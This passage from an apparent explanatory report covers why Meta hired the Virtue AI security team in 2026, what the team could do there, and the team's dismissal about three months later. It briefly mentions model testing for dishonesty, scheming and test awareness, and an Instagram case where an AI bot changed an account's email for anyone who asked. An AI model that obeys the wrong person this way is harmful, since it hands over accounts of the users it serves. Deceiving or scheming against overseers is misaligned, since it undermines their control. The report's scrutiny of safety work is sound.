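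The founders could still have influenced a release. Under the framework, the relevant research and product teams review the assessment of the risk remaining after safeguards, and Meta can bring in specialists from engineering, security and other fields when it first assesses a model. Li and Song worked in the product organization and Koyejo in research, so any of them might have taken part. If Li had thought a new model was too dangerous to release, she could have argued against it in a review, but under the published rules she couldn't have blocked it herself.

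They would have had more practical power over smaller decisions that the framework doesn't cover, such as whether Muse may send an email without asking. That is a product decision, and Friedman or someone under him could probably have made it on Li's advice.

### What came out of it

No paper, tool or part of Muse is publicly known to be the team's work at Meta, and Meta hasn't publicly credited the team with anything. A paper listing one of the founders as a Meta employee could exist, since researchers often publish without a company announcement.

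The reports of the team's hiring and exit were 14 weeks apart, which is little time for a research project, especially for people who have to learn their way around a company of Meta's size. Security work also tends to stay private. If Song found a serious flaw in Muse in August, Meta had good reason to fix it quietly.

The team's recent work on Agents' Last Exam and DTap, the platform for attacking agents, came out before the move to Meta. It is easy to mistake for Meta's own work.

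The July evaluation report, the most relevant Meta publication from the period, credits other people. Its title page lists the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the "AI Security Team" as authors, and Nathaniel Li, who is not related to the Virtue hiring, as the contact. Some of the Virtue staff could have joined one of those teams by 9 July, but too late to contribute much.

Meta's existing teams had already tested the model with automated attacks and outside red teamers, and had checked it for dishonesty, scheming and signs that it could tell when someone was testing it. The Virtue AI team may have found that several colleagues were already doing parts of its job. This could have helped, by giving the team people to work with and existing tests to use. It could equally have led to arguments about who was responsible for what.

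On 2 September, Wang told Axios that safety was "one of the most important topics internally right now". He said Meta had meaningfully increased its investment in safety and alignment and had not yet needed to pause any work over safety concerns. The Virtue hiring was presumably part of that investment, but the article doesn't mention it. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 that day but held back its longest-reasoning version for more safety testing.

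The Muse agent, launched six days later, is the most likely place for the team's work to have ended up. Li and Song had enough time before the launch to attack the agent and get specific security holes fixed, but probably not enough for the redesign of its permissions that Li would have wanted.

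## How the arrangement ended

Meta told Gold that it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI, and the story ran on 2 October 2026. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, blamed clashing work styles. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn’t work out as planned," he said. He added that MSL remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk.

"Clashing work styles" is Gold's paraphrase, so Stone may have put it differently. The sentence Gold quoted gives no reason and doesn't identify who ended the arrangement. Meta probably ended it, since the company described the exit as letting people go, though the headline used the gentler "parts ways".

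The next day, the Korean site iNews24 ran a short story by 전 (2026), *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* ("Meta dismisses AI safety experts three months after hiring them"). It repeated Stone's explanation and added some background on the team, but had no new source for the team's exit.

### Three months or four

Gold wrote that the exit came four months after the team joined, while 전 wrote that it came a little over three months after. 전's figure is closer, since Gold's report on 2 October came three months and a week after Axios reported the hiring on 25 June.

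Nobody has published the dates the team started and stopped work. Axios wrote in June that the founders "are joining", but people often start a job some weeks after accepting it. Meta may also have told the staff well before it told Gold. Someone who started in mid-July and left in late September would have worked there for about ten weeks.

Meta launched the Muse agent on day 75 of the 99, so most of the team's time at the company probably came before the launch. News of the exit came 24 days after the launch.

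### Who left and where they went

Gold's report didn't say how many people were leaving or which founders were among them. Its wording suggests the whole group, but one or two people could have stayed, perhaps in Koyejo's part of the lab. The article named Li, Song and Koyejo as June hires but didn't say individually that any of them had been dismissed, though a reader could easily conclude that Meta had dismissed all three. All three probably did leave, because Stone would have had good reason to mention it if Meta had kept a founder.

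The terms of the exit are unclear, as are the terms of the hiring. New employees at many technology companies receive none of their shares in the first year, so someone who left after three months might have received little more than a salary and a signing bonus. But founders who join through a team hire can often negotiate protection against early dismissal, and these founders may have done so. If Meta also licensed Virtue's software, it may or may not have kept the licence.

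Nobody has reported where the team went. All three founders were professors when Meta hired them, so returning to full-time university work would be the simplest outcome. 전 described Song as a Berkeley professor in October, but she already was one in June, so the description doesn't show what she did next. Some staff could have gone back to Virtue, though Sohaib Shaikh had Li's old job by then.

They could also have joined one of Meta's competitors. Since Meta released the team after three months, it is unlikely to have hired them mainly to keep them away from rivals. An FTC commissioner had worried about that motive in team hires generally.

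Li, Song, Koyejo and Virtue AI appear to have said nothing publicly about the exit by early December. Severance agreements often limit what former employees can say about a company, so the founders may not have been free to comment. The only account of what went wrong therefore comes from Meta, which has not given details, and neither side's silence is easy to interpret.

### Meta's explanation

A clash of working styles is the only explanation with a named source, and it is quite plausible. The founders came from universities, where researchers choose many of their own questions and can spend years on one project. Their DTap platform had taken 20 months to build, while Meta was trying to launch Muse within eleven weeks of the hiring.

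Li wanted to build security into a product's design from the start, which would have made this harder because Meta's staff were already using Muse when she arrived. A proposal in August to give the agent much less access to the inbox might have been very unwelcome, even if it might have been sensible in January.

The Virtue team had worked to commercial deadlines before, launching two products in the first four months of 2026. Meta had been one of its customers, so Meta's staff had a chance to see how the team worked before hiring it. That experience may have misled both sides, because a supplier can leave the customer to argue about how to use a product, while an employee has to take part in the argument.

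Li and Song reported to Friedman, but Koyejo reported to Fergus. Even if Li and Friedman couldn't work together, that wouldn't explain why Koyejo had to leave as well. Perhaps Koyejo didn't leave, or the founders had agreed to go together, or someone above both managers decided to end the arrangement. Any of these would fit what Stone said.

His explanation was also convenient for Meta, since he blamed nobody in particular and didn't suggest that the team had done poor work or that Meta had ignored its advice. It may still be true, but a spokesperson would probably have said much the same after a more serious disagreement.

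### A dispute over priorities or authority

The founders may have had less influence than they had hoped, since they had no known power to stop a release and other teams were already doing similar work. They may also have argued with those teams over who should test the agent, or with Friedman over what it should be allowed to do.

The timing also fits this, since Meta was dealing with security flaws in Muse just before the launch and in the weeks after it. A security team might well have wanted to delay the launch. Equally, once Muse was out, Meta might have decided it no longer needed a second group to attack it.

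But no one has reported a dispute of this kind, even from an unnamed source. The security problems don't show that there was one, because most large software launches have flaws, and the Virtue team might have found the first problem itself. Meta also held back one version of Muse Spark 1.3 in September for more safety testing, so its managers were willing to delay at least some releases.

This explanation is hard to separate from Meta's own. Suppose Li wanted Muse to ask the user before emailing any stranger, and Friedman's team thought this would make the agent too annoying. Li might call that a dispute over safety, while Friedman might call it a difference in how people like to work. To judge which description was more accurate, one would need to know what the team had asked for and who had refused it.

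### Turmoil at Meta

Meta was unsettled when the Virtue AI team joined in June 2026. *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* (Klaric, 2026) draws on a Reuters investigation to describe a plan that Zuckerberg and his senior executives made in January. Under "Project OT", short for Organization Transformation, AI would take over much of the daily work so that Meta could shrink many teams by as much as 60% through layoffs and transfers. Meta planned one wave of cuts for May and another for November.

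Zuckerberg decided the night before the first wave of layoffs to stop planning the November cuts. Meta still laid off about 10% of its employees on 20 May. Some 8,000 people lost their jobs, and Meta moved another 7,000 to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Together, these groups made up nearly a fifth of the company.

Many of the people who moved went to a new division called Applied AI, where they wrote coding puzzles and other material for training Meta's models. Meta had drafted them rather than asking for volunteers, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*, and one worker called the division "literally the gulag". By June it had 6,500 people. Stan (2026) reported in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that an employee took over a livestream open to thousands of staff to insult an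 executive, and that Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious".

To repair morale, Meta said it would limit managers to about 20 direct reports instead of 50, let Applied AI engineers apply for other jobs in the company, and improve its office kitchens.

Employees also complained about surveillance. In April, Meta began recording the clicks, keystrokes and browsing of its US staff to train AI agents, and more than 1,600 people signed a petition against it. The Straits Times reported that Meta suspended the program on 22 June, after private conversations and performance data became visible to the whole company. Axios broke the news of the Virtue hiring three days after the suspension.

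The reorganization may also have made Meta's products less secure. Product and infrastructure teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to AI training work, on top of the layoffs, and Klaric linked the upheaval to a series of embarrassing failures. In one, anyone could take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change the email address on it. Virtue's founders had spent years studying how to prevent agents from obeying the wrong person, as the bot did.

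Several prominent people left Meta's AI effort around this time. Yann LeCun, who had led its AI research since 2013, left at the end of 2025, after Meta made him report to Alexandr Wang. Emily Dalton Smith took charge of an overhaul of Meta's internal AI tools in April 2026 and was leaving by June, according to The Next Web's *Meta executive leading internal AI overhaul departs after two months*. She had been at Meta since 2015, so her short time in the role is better evidence about the overhaul than about her fit with the company.

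Andrew Tulloch's departure was the closest in time to the Virtue team's. Tulloch was a researcher at TBD Lab who had co-founded the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab. The day after the Muse launch, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch was leaving and had delayed his departure until after the launch. Albergotti relied on one unnamed source and found no clear reason for the move.

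Tulloch had become famous for a pay offer from Meta that the Wall Street Journal said could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Stone called that report "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to Gizmodo. Tulloch later joined Meta anyway, for an unknown sum, and stayed for about ten months. His exit may have little in common with that of the small Virtue security team beyond the timing, because he seems to have chosen to leave, whereas Meta said it was letting the team go.

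This turmoil doesn't explain the October decision very well. Meta hired the Virtue team five weeks after the May layoffs, when it already knew it was cutting jobs elsewhere. The team joined a division that was getting more money and people, and nobody has reported that the team belonged to Applied AI. (Friedman's group had a similar name, Products and Applied Research.) Meta had called off the second wave of layoffs, which might have included the team, in May.

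Saving money is an even weaker explanation. Meta earned more than $26 billion in the first three months of 2026 and planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI investments that year. If Meta paid 25 people from Virtue an average of $2 million a year each, a figure invented for this example, the annual cost would have been $50 million, or about three hours of that spending.

Layoffs also tend to remove only part of a team. If Meta had picked people at random at the same rate as in May, a group of ten would have lost one person on average. The exit of a whole group that had arrived together suggests a decision about that group specifically.

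The turmoil is more believable as a background cause. A manager who has just lost a quarter of a team has less time to help newcomers settle in, and employees who have seen 8,000 colleagues leave may be wary of outsiders hired to check their work. These conditions could easily have turned an ordinary disagreement into a reason to end the arrangement after three months, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

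### Regulation and Meta's reply

Gold took the departures as a sign that Meta was still working out its strategy on AI and AI safety amid new calls for regulation in Washington. 전 made a similar connection and added that Zuckerberg preferred to let AI developers set their own pace rather than have outside regulation set it.

Two weeks before the exit became public, Zuckerberg said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, and he distanced Meta from calls for a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He expected market forces and competition to push companies towards safer models, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

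Neither Gold nor 전 reported a connection between these views and the decision to let the team go. If anything, the views are a reason to keep security researchers, because a company that wants to be trusted with its own safety needs people who can find its mistakes. The exit made Zuckerberg's position a little harder to defend, because Meta had lost a well-known group of these researchers and hadn't said who would take over their work.

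No safety researcher or policymaker seems to have commented publicly on the exit. This may simply reflect how little there was to comment on.

Stone said the lab remained focused on safety, which was Meta's only reply to the obvious worry. This was probably true in the limited sense that safety work continued. Meta still had the teams that tested its models before the Virtue staff arrived, and it published a model card for Muse Wonder ten days after Gold's report.
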